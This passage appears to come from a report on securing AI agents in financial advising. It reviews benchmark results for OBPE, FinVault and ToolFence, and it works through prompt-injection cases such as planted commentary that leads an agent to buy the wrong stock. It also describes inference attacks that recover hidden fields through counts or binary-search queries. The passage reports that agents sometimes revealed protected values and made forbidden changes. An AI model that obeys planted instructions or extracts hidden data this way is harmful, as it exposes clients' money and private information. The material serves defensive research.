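| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change made | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the prompt rules, the agents revealed much less in their answers but read almost as much as before. A firm that checked only the final answers would have thought the prompt was working well.

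The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% somewhat overstates the evidence because many of the tasks were similar. The 71 tasks belonged to 35 groups, the largest with 12 tasks and 23 with only one. Weighting each group equally gives a better measure of the effect, which is still large. By that measure, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and increased safe and useful results by 21.8 points, or 19.1 points when a second model did the judging.

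The fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% partly reflects the test's design. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy was supposed to refuse or hold the request, and all 12 counted as unfulfilled. Agents with OBPE fulfilled about 73% of the other 59. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the test cannot show how often OBPE would disrupt ordinary work.

Another comparison, using Claude Sonnet alone, is useful for deciding how detailed the firm's reading rules should be. The researchers added the protections one layer at a time:

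| Protections | Trials without a trace failure |
|---|---|
| Limits on requests and rows | 46.7% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% |
| Also masking fields and limiting what the agent can write | 88.6% |
| Also masking patterns within text | 100.0% |

The tasks were chosen to need these protections, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. But R1 resembles the first layer, so the test suggests that this layer would leave a lot of sensitive data within reach. Pattern masking scored perfectly in this test, but it can't be relied on to find every secret in an adviser's notes, since it might recognise a tax number and miss a sentence about a divorce.

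Trace failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials when a second model reviewed the agent's messages, because the reviewer received the text only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

The researchers report no results from the version that Redpanda, their employer, runs in production. They also found a fault in their simulated systems that affected 116 trials in the primary comparison. Excluding those trials changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points.

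The test did not include a live financial system. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from Redpanda, demonstrates the company's approach with agents that monitor markets and rebalance portfolios across separate client accounts. The demonstration limits each agent's data by client and requires approval for trades above a threshold. These controls make it closer to the example than Jira is, but it does not provide a failure rate.

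### Working out what the boundary removed

Removing a field does not help if the agent can infer its value from the remaining data. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full version of OBPE, the answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents worked it out from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format.

In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and reported how many records matched each search. These counts revealed parts of the email address. The same method could reveal the client's income. Suppose it lies between $0 and $1,024,000, and the agent can ask whether the income for account 0217 exceeds a given amount. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions would find her income to within $1,000.

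PostgreSQL's column permissions would block these questions, because a user who cannot read a column cannot search on it either. That protection disappears if a gateway sends the query under a broader login and then removes the hidden fields from the results. The gateway then has to refuse the agent's searches on hidden fields while still allowing the firm's own rules to use them. Millstone and colleagues suggest other defences, such as limiting the number of queries, but tested none of them.

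Filtering can also cause mistakes. Suppose the adviser wants X to be 5% of everything the client owns, and the client has a second account worth $500,000 that the agent can't see. The correct holding is 5% of $1,500,000, which is $75,000 or 750 shares, so the agent should sell 450. If it treats the visible account as the client's total wealth, it will propose selling 700.

The firm also has to control who can read information that the agent saves. An agent might use a client's income to calculate that she can afford to lose $50,000, then store that figure in its memory. If the marketing department later asks the same agent which clients can afford risky products, the stored figure reveals something about her income even though marketing cannot read the income column. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes recording every column that contributed to a stored value. Software would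 then return the value only to departments allowed to read every sensitive column in that record. This works only if the record is complete, and the firm must recheck stored values whenever it adds a column to the sensitive list.

### Whose instruction the agent follows

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The text could be in an email, a web page, a research report or the client's own file. Models receive this text in the same context as the adviser's request and do not reliably distinguish between them.

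Surapani and colleagues treat this as a problem of authority. The agent may read the document but may not take instructions from it. If it follows instructions in the document, whoever wrote them can use the agent's credential, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The possible harm therefore depends more on what the agent can do than on how cleverly the text is written. An agent that can only summarise reports might produce a misleading summary, while one that can trade might buy the wrong stock.

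Limits on amounts do not stop planted text from changing what the agent buys. Suppose the adviser tells the agent to invest $20,000 of the sale proceeds in the first stock on the firm's approved list. While checking the market, the agent reads a commentary with a planted instruction to buy stock Z, and it proposes a $20,000 order for Z. The account and the amount are right, and Z is a share, so the order breaks none of the mandate's limits. The client still has to approve the order, but she may not know which stock is first on the firm's list. A payment has the same weakness if the amount is correct but the recipient's account number came from a forged email.

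*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated financial work and found average attack success rates from 6.7% to 50.0%, depending on the model. None of the defences it tested was robust.

Filters that look for suspicious text can reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter and model together let through 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64%. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend treating filters as an extra layer and putting the main control at the point where the agent acts.

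One of their suggestions is to withdraw an agent's permission to make changes after it reads untrusted material, until someone authorises the change again. This would suit an agent that mostly reads. But in the example, the agent reads a note or a market report before nearly every trade, so nearly every order would need fresh authorisation. The client's approval might count as that authorisation, as long as she can tell where the choice of stock came from.

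The firm could also use one agent for outside research and another for client records. Millstone and colleagues cite a warning by the software writer Simon Willison against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The example's agent has all three. Robinhood's wide read access creates a similar risk for a customer whose agent also reads the web. With separate agents, an instruction planted in a research report could not directly reach the client files. It could still influence the research agent's recommendation, so the client-records agent should treat that recommendation as untrusted too.

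### ToolFence and the source of each argument

Some tasks require an agent to act on information in documents. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent has to take the recipient's details from the bill. The system must distinguish the bill the user named from any other document that contains an account number.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, do this by recording where each sensitive argument is allowed to come from. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model receives the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. It lists the calls that the task needs and gives each argument one of three rules:

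- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool.
- The agent may choose the value, because it is not sensitive.

Ordinary software then checks every call against this list. It also checks the stage of the task and how many times the agent has already used the permission. In the paper's main example, a user authorises one payment of $100 to BillPay. The software accepts that payment but rejects a payment of $100 to anyone else, even if the agent has read text that names another recipient.

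If the agent needs a call that is not on the list, a second model decides whether to add it. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the software checks the values as usual.

The order to buy stock could have these rules:

| Argument | Correct value | Permitted source |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0217 | The firm's record of the task |
| Side | Buy | The adviser's request |
| Amount | $20,000 | The adviser's request |
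| Security | The first stock on the approved list | The tool that reads the approved list |

The order for Z fails if Z appears only in the market commentary. But the order could pass if Z is seventh on the approved list, because the software checks whether the value appears in the permitted output. The firm could prevent this with a tool that returns only the first stock.

ToolFence, like AgentCap, has difficulty with calculated values such as the 700 shares. Its instructions for adding permissions tell the reviewing model to reject sensitive values that the agent generated itself. If the firm lets the agent choose any quantity, the source check will not stop an order for 7,000 shares. The software can check the quantity's source if the gateway calculates the correct sale itself.

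Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with other defences on four benchmarks. With the model Qwen3-max, the results were:

| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text appears | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Material read during the task | 21.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
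| ASB | Material read during the task, or the agent's memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Several records read over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 50.3% |

Across four models and 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest rate of successful attacks. Without an attack, it reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3-max completed by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

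The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Llama 3.3-70B on ASB. Without the checks on arguments, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, which is good evidence that checking only the tool is not enough. Without the model that reviews missing permissions, attacks stayed rare but completed tasks fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent completed with no defence. ToolFence therefore depends on a language model to stay useful, even though ordinary software makes the final check.

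On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, ToolFence increased the average task time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, or by 63%. CaMeL, a stricter system that separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, took 81.7 seconds. Four extra seconds would hardly matter for an adviser's planned sale, but they might for a strategy that depends on reacting quickly to prices.

The long tasks in AgentLAB remained the main weakness. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of attacks succeeded on the three models that could complete that test. The attacker's text, spread over several records, made a harmful step look necessary for the work, which could lead the reviewing model to permit it.

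In a separate test, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the calls because the number came from a permitted source. The same problem would arise if an adviser copied a client's new bank details from a forged email into an instruction. The firm could instead require the details to come from the client's verified record, and require a call to the client on a number it already has before anyone changes that record.
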